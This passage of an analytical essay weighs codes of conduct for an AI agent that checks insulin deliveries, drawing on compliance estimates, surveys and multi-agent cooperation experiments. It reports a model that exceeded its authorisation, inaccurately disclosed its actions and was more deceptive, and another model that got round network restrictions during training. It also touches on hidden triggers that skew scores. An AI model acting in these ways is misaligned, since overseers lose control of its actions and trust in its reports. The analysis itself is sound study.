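An average would barely reveal a hidden trigger of this kind. Suppose one test report in 20 contains a cue that raises the insulin agent's failure rate by 22 percentage points. The agent's overall p would drop by only about one percentage point. But if the cue were the layout of one supplier's certificates, most of the extra failures would affect that supplier's customers.

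### A model that exceeded its scope

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complex tasks with less human help than earlier ones. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and describing its work to users.

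However, the same model was less likely than before to stop short of finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said that it remains difficult to build an agent that pushes through obstacles and also stays within its limits. So p need not rise from one model to the next, and an overall compliance score can hide a decline in compliance with the most important clause. A warehouse agent that never gave up on a booking would usually be useful, but it would be dangerous when the manager tried to ship bad insulin.

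Chan points out that the evaluations in OpenAI's published safety report on an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, did not clearly test whether the model kept to an agreed scope, for instance by pausing for approval when it should.

Press accounts of OpenAI's decision give no failure rates, so they can't be used to estimate p. But the decision casts doubt on the assumption that a misapplied Code B still scores 40. A model that exceeds its authority could lock the manager out when its code tells it only to report him. If a quarter of the failures under Code B were wrongful interventions worth −150, the break-even point would drop from 0.83 to 0.78. If half of them were, it would drop to 0.70. Code A would compare better only because Code B had become much less safe.

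The developer can protect Code B by giving the agent no means of cancelling deliveries or locking anyone out. It can't do this for Code A, which needs those powers. But technical limits can fail. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to be working offline, got round its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. In that time, a warehouse agent could send away several lorries.

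OpenAI responded by holding the model back while it investigates the cause, rather than relaxing the standard on scope so that the model could pass. That is sensible when a model is likely to break any code it is given. Replacing Code A with Code B helps if the agent misjudges when to intervene, but not if it intervenes regardless of its code.

### Putting a figure on p

A developer with only the published scores might guess that p is between 0.70 and 0.95, with every value equally likely. The average is 0.825, at which Code A is worth about 56 points and Code B about 57. Since both payoffs are linear in p, uncertainty alone does not favour the cautious code. Whether the scores are likely to be too high or too low matters more.

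The measured rates of compliance could be too low if the researchers chose hard prompts or the judges kept too closely to the wording of a bad rule. They could be too high if the model recognised the tests, had trained on similar ones, or had a hidden trigger that the researchers missed. For an agent that can cancel deliveries, overestimates are probably the more important error, since much of the published testing uses simpler situations than it would meet at work. If the two codes were nearly tied, this would favour Code B.

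General compliance rates also cover all cases, whereas the choice between the two codes depends on p, the share of the agent's cancellations that would be right. Suppose the agent reads 1,000 test reports, of which 10 are for unsafe insulin, and judges 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It then condemns about 9.9 unsafe batches and 9.9 good ones, so p is only 0.5. To reach 0.83, it would have to condemn only about 2 good batches in every 1,000. The scores for whole specifications were never meant to measure this kind of accuracy, and none comes close to the level required.

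The developer can measure this p directly by installing Code B and recording, for each real report, whether the agent would have cancelled the delivery under Code A. Pharmacists can then check the proposed cancellations. To estimate a p near 0.83 to within two percentage points, they would need to check about 1,400 of them, and more if many came from the same supplier's certificates. If the agent proposed 20 cancellations per 1,000 reports, it would have to read about 70,000 reports to produce that many.

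## How users, rival developers and other agents change which code is best

The best code for the insulin agent also depends on how customers, competing developers and other companies' agents respond to it. For example, a model that applies Code A (intervene) correctly in 95 per cent of cases does no good in a warehouse that refuses to use it.

### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

The best-known evidence about users comes from research on self-driving cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys about cars that must choose between killing pedestrians and killing their own passengers. The participants were US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

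In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

People were less keen to own a car that minimised deaths. When asked to imagine riding with a family member, they rated their likelihood of buying one at a median of 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. Programming it to kill its passenger to save ten others got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in their own.

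A law could stop people from leaving the sacrifice to others. But most participants disliked the idea, and their median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore argue that requiring the better code could cause more deaths than the code prevented, because people who rejected the regulated cars would go on driving themselves and have more accidents.

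Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region. If everyone switched to self-driving cars, 900 of those people would live, and the code that minimises deaths would save another 10. A law requiring that code would do more harm than good if it put off more than about one buyer in 90, because the dilemmas in which the code matters are much rarer than ordinary crashes.

Later writers have questioned how strongly people resist these cars. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths, and that most cars carry only one person. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns that such surveys may not reflect real situations. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports a virtual driving experiment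 in which participants tended to minimise deaths even when they had to sacrifice themselves. However, someone who makes that sacrifice while driving in a simulator might still not buy a car that would make it for them.

Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change because the issue was so new. Their surveys are reasonable evidence that people can approve of a code and still avoid products that follow it, but weak evidence of how many sales a developer would lose.

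### Where lost customers go

The warehouse manager is in a similar position to the passenger, since Code A protects patients partly by overriding him. Suppose every wholesaler would accept Code B (refuse and report), but some would reject Code A and use an agent with no rule, which is worth zero points per case. When p is 0.9, Code A is worth 75 points per case and Code B is worth 58. Code A is better only if the agent still handles at least 77 per cent of the cases it would have handled under Code B.

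That figure refers to cases rather than customers, and the wholesalers with the most to hide are probably the most likely to leave. If a fifth of wholesalers rejected Code A, and those wholesalers accounted for half of the suspect deliveries, Code A would average 37.5 points over all the cases, below Code B's 58.

Which code is better also depends on what those wholesalers would use instead. If they moved to an equally reliable agent with Code B, their cases would still be worth 58 points each, and Code A would be the better choice however many left. The developer should therefore ask the customers it expects to lose what they would switch to. A law requiring Code A in every agent would stop them from switching to a laxer agent, but they could still book their lorries by hand.

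### Agents that give more than their share

Insulin agents may also have to share resources such as cold storage or scarce stock with other companies' agents. Researchers often study such situations with *public-goods games*, in which players choose how much money to put into a common pool. The pool grows and everyone gets an equal share, so the group does best if all contribute, but each player does better by keeping its own money.

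Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, ran 108 of these games with ten agents each. Each game tripled all contributions and divided them equally among the ten agents, so an agent got back only 0.3 tokens for each token it gave. Some groups included one or two simple programs that gave everything they had in every round. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 controlled the other agents.

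Without these programs, contributions typically started at about 55 per cent of an agent's wealth and then fell, by about 3 percentage points a round in the baseline condition. One constant giver almost stopped the decline, and two reversed it. But the other agents also gave less relative to what they expected their partners to give, so they were partly free-riding. When Hu and colleagues moved the agents into a single round with nine strangers, those that had played with constant givers were generally no more generous than the rest. GPT-4.1 was an exception, but only after games with two constant givers in which everyone could see who gave what.

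Hu and colleagues left the constant givers' earnings out of their analysis, but under the rules of the game these programs must do worse than partners who give less. Suppose all ten agents have 10 tokens, one gives everything and the others give half. The generous agent ends the round with 16.5 tokens and each of the others with 21.5. If it had also given half, all ten would have ended with 20. Giving everything therefore leaves it 3.5 tokens worse off and the others 13.5 better off in total. A developer that counts everyone's interests equally could approve of this, but the agent's user might not.

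In Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe may destroy whatever the players have kept. An equal share is 20 units. Groups of six copies of the same model got very different results, averaged here over risks of catastrophe from zero to certainty:

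| Six copies of | Games that reached the target | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 |

Grok usually contributed far more than its share, even after the group had reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues put two models in the same group, every other model earned more than Grok. Most also contributed less as the number of Grok players rose. In groups with five Grok players, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed an average of 10.5 units, about half its usual amount. Groups that included Grok still nearly always reached the target.

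Grok was therefore exploited, in the sense that others saved money because it overpaid. But nobody had instructed it to be generous, and the game did not display the running total, so it may have failed to detect that the group had already reached the target.

Generosity can also fail when nobody takes advantage of it. In the shared-lake simulations of *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of smaller models told to be altruistic sometimes caught so few fish that they starved. Groups of larger models did better when they were altruistic.

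### A margin for unreliable partners

The Gemini players almost always gave exactly 2 units a round. This is ideal when everyone does it, but it leaves nothing to cover a player who gives less. Qwen players usually gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. With five Gemini players and one Qwen player, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, and it often missed because the Qwen player gave nothing in the last round. Claude players tended to give slightly more than their share, which could cover the shortfall.

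A small extra payment can be worthwhile even for a player who cares only about itself. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 90 per cent. A player who gives 20 units keeps 20 if the group succeeds, but has an expected payoff of 2 if it fails. Giving 2 more units early on covers one missed payment and guarantees that the player keeps 18. The extra payment is the better choice if the chance that a partner will miss one payment is above about 11 per cent.

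The equivalent for an insulin agent might be to keep some stock in reserve in case another wholesaler's agent fails to deliver. The reserve would be a waste if every agent always delivered.

### Conditional cooperators

Neither experiment compares agents that always cooperate with agents that cooperate only when others do. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, come closer. They asked three models to write strategies for three games, telling them to favour either the group or themselves, and then had the models turn each strategy into a program. In the public-goods game, many of the programs written to favour the group cooperated conditionally. Those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini roughly followed the rule of cooperating if at least one of the three other players had just done so, while those by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were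 closer to requiring that all three had.

Willis and colleagues did not test these rules directly against unconditional cooperation, but their game is simple enough that we can calculate what each would earn. Four players play 20 rounds. In each round, every cooperator adds half a point to each player's score, including its own, and every defector adds one point to its own score. Conditional players cooperate in the first round.

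| The other three players | Always cooperate | Cooperate if at least one other did | Cooperate only if all others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the same rule | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Two follow the same rule, one always defects | 30 | 30 | 20.5 |
| All always defect | 10 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

The lenient conditional rule does at least as well as unconditional cooperation in each of these groups, and much better among defectors. The strict rule does worse when there is a single defector, because the three willing players stop cooperating with each other. This also lowers the defector's score from 50 to 21.5, so a strict rule might deter players who can anticipate it, but it does no good against an agent that defects by mistake.

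Conditional agents also have to decide what evidence to rely on. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises when it is in their interest, which is a reason to judge other agents by what they do instead of what they announce. But an example in the paper shows that breaking a promise can help everyone. Three fishermen share a lake that will collapse if they catch more than nine fish in total. One has promised to catch two, and the others then say they will catch four each. If everyone keeps their word, the lake collapses and nobody earns anything. If the first fisherman catches only one, the lake survives and all three keep their catch.

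### Which agents users keep

Users may switch to other people's agents if they see those agents getting higher payoffs. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude, selfish or group-minded, chosen by a user with a higher payoff. Welfare, measured from 0 for the worst possible total payoff to 100 for the best, was much lower when the agents played in large groups.

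| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared natural resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help cooperation because some contain only cooperators, whose high earnings lead others to imitate them. Under the rules of the public-goods game, an agent also loses more by cooperating in a large group, because it gets back half of what it contributes in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64.

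A simulation by Huynh and colleagues was more encouraging. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, imitation favoured Gemini, which gave exactly its share, provided the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen, which gave the least. The two simulations used different games and models, so they don't establish how real customers would behave. But both suggest that a developer should ask whether users would keep a cooperative agent, as well as how much good it would do if they did.

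More capable agents will not necessarily be better partners. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models that reason at length before answering become free-riders in public-goods games.

### Two developers and a strict code

Suppose two developers sell AI agents that check insulin deliveries for wholesalers. Under the strict code, an agent that finds a suspect delivery reports it to the national medicines inspectorate. Under the loose code, it reports only to a manager at the wholesaler. If both developers adopt the strict code, the inspectorate hires people to read the reports, and careless wholesalers have no laxer agent to switch to. If only one developer adopts it, nobody reads its agents' reports, and its customers start to leave.

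The scores below are invented. They combine each developer's sales with the good its agent does for patients, and North's score comes first.

| | South strict | South loose |
|---|---|---|
| **North strict** | 60, 60 | 0, 40 |
| **North loose** | 40, 0 | 30, 30 |

The strict code is the ideal code, since it gives the highest total if both developers adopt it. But a developer that adopts it alone gets the lowest score in the table. If North treats South's conduct as fixed and thinks South will be strict with probability q, North's expected score is 60q with the strict code and 30 + 10q with the loose code. North should then be strict only if q is above 0.6. If North counts both developers' scores equally, the threshold falls to 0.2.

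Now suppose that South has a 10 per cent chance of adopting the strict code if North stays loose, but may be more likely to adopt it if North goes first. The loose code is then worth 31 to North and 58 to the two developers together. The value of the strict code depends on how South would respond:

| Chance that South is strict if North is | Strict code, North's score | Strict code, both scores |
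|---|---|---|
| 10% (no influence) | 6 | 48 |
| 30% | 18 | 64 |
| 60% | 36 | 88 |

If North has no influence, the loose code is better both for North alone and for the two developers together. If North's example raises the chance to 30 per cent, the strict code is better for the two together but not for North alone. At 60 per cent, the strict code is also better for North alone.

A careful actualist would use this second calculation, because South's response is part of what would happen if North adopted a code. An actualist who assumes that South will do the same thing whatever North chooses is making a factual mistake, unless South really would. Possibilists should reason in the same way, because South's choice is not one of North's own later acts. The same correction applies to the fishing community with small nets, where a single trawler might do a great deal of harm if the neighbours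 copied its owner.

North must also distinguish influencing South from predicting what it will do. Suppose both companies hired the same consultant, who usually gives all her clients the same advice. If North then adopts the strict code, this is a sign that South will too, but South would have followed her advice whatever North did. An actualist asks what South would do if North chose differently, so this correlation doesn't count as influence.

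### What would make a rival follow

In this example, if South sees that North is committed to the strict code, South gets 60 by adopting it too and 40 by keeping the loose code, so a well-informed South should adopt it even if it cares only about its own score. South might hesitate because it doubts that North's model follows the published code, or because it expects North to give up after losing a few customers. North could address the first doubt by letting outsiders test the model, and the second by signing long contracts that include the strict code.

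The problem is harder if South can win more customers by staying loose. Suppose a developer that stays loose while the other is strict scores 70 instead of 40. South then has a reason to stay loose even if it is sure North will remain strict. If North takes South's conduct as fixed, the loose code gives North a higher score of its own at any value of q.

North could still improve South's incentives by announcing a conditional code, under which it will stay strict after the first year only if South has joined it. Over two years, South would score 120 if it followed North, but 100 if it gained customers with the loose code in the first year and both companies used that code in the second. This works only if South believes the announcement and each company can check the other's conduct.

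### Evidence about rivals and regulators

There is little direct evidence that one developer's published code changes what its competitors or regulators do. Similar clauses in two companies' codes don't show that one influenced the other, because both companies may have been responding to the same incident or law. Better evidence would be a company saying that it had changed a clause because of a rival's code, or a regulator copying a rule that only one developer had used.

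Research on the race to build more powerful AI gives some indirect evidence. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the main scenario, each company puts half of its computing power into research on more capable models, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one company cuts that research almost to nothing, its two rivals each cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. If all three cut it almost to nothing, the risk falls to 6 per cent.

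If the rivals ignored the first company's restraint, the risk would be about 61 per cent by Gan's formula. So the company's own restraint accounts for about 14 of the 18 percentage points by which the risk falls, and its rivals' reaction accounts for about 4. That reaction is worth counting, but it is far too small to replace an agreement.

One company's restraint can also make its rivals speed up. In Gan's model, a small amount of restraint has this effect if the prize is less than three times as valuable as what each company would keep without winning it. These figures describe an illustrative scenario about research speed, with a risk of catastrophe that Gan takes from other forecasters, so North can't use them to predict how South would respond to a moral code. But they do show why North can't assume that setting a good example will help.

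*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on their position in the race and on their opponents' earlier choices. Unsafe development was attractive to those who had fallen behind because it gave them a chance to catch up. These findings come from exploratory analyses, but if companies behave similarly, a strict code could encourage rivals to act more safely while tempting the company that adopted it to act less safely once it fell behind.

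Companies can also act together. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings on safety standards. The accord is voluntary, but its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. If that happened, a standard that companies had adopted by choice would also bind their competitors. But Gan notes that the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Without them, North might not be able to tell whether South's agents were following the strict code or South was only advertising it.

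North can't yet estimate its influence precisely, but it can calculate how much it would need. If South has a 10 per cent chance of adopting the strict code without North's example, North's adoption would have to raise the chance to about 23 per cent for the two companies together to do better, and to about 52 per cent for North itself to gain.
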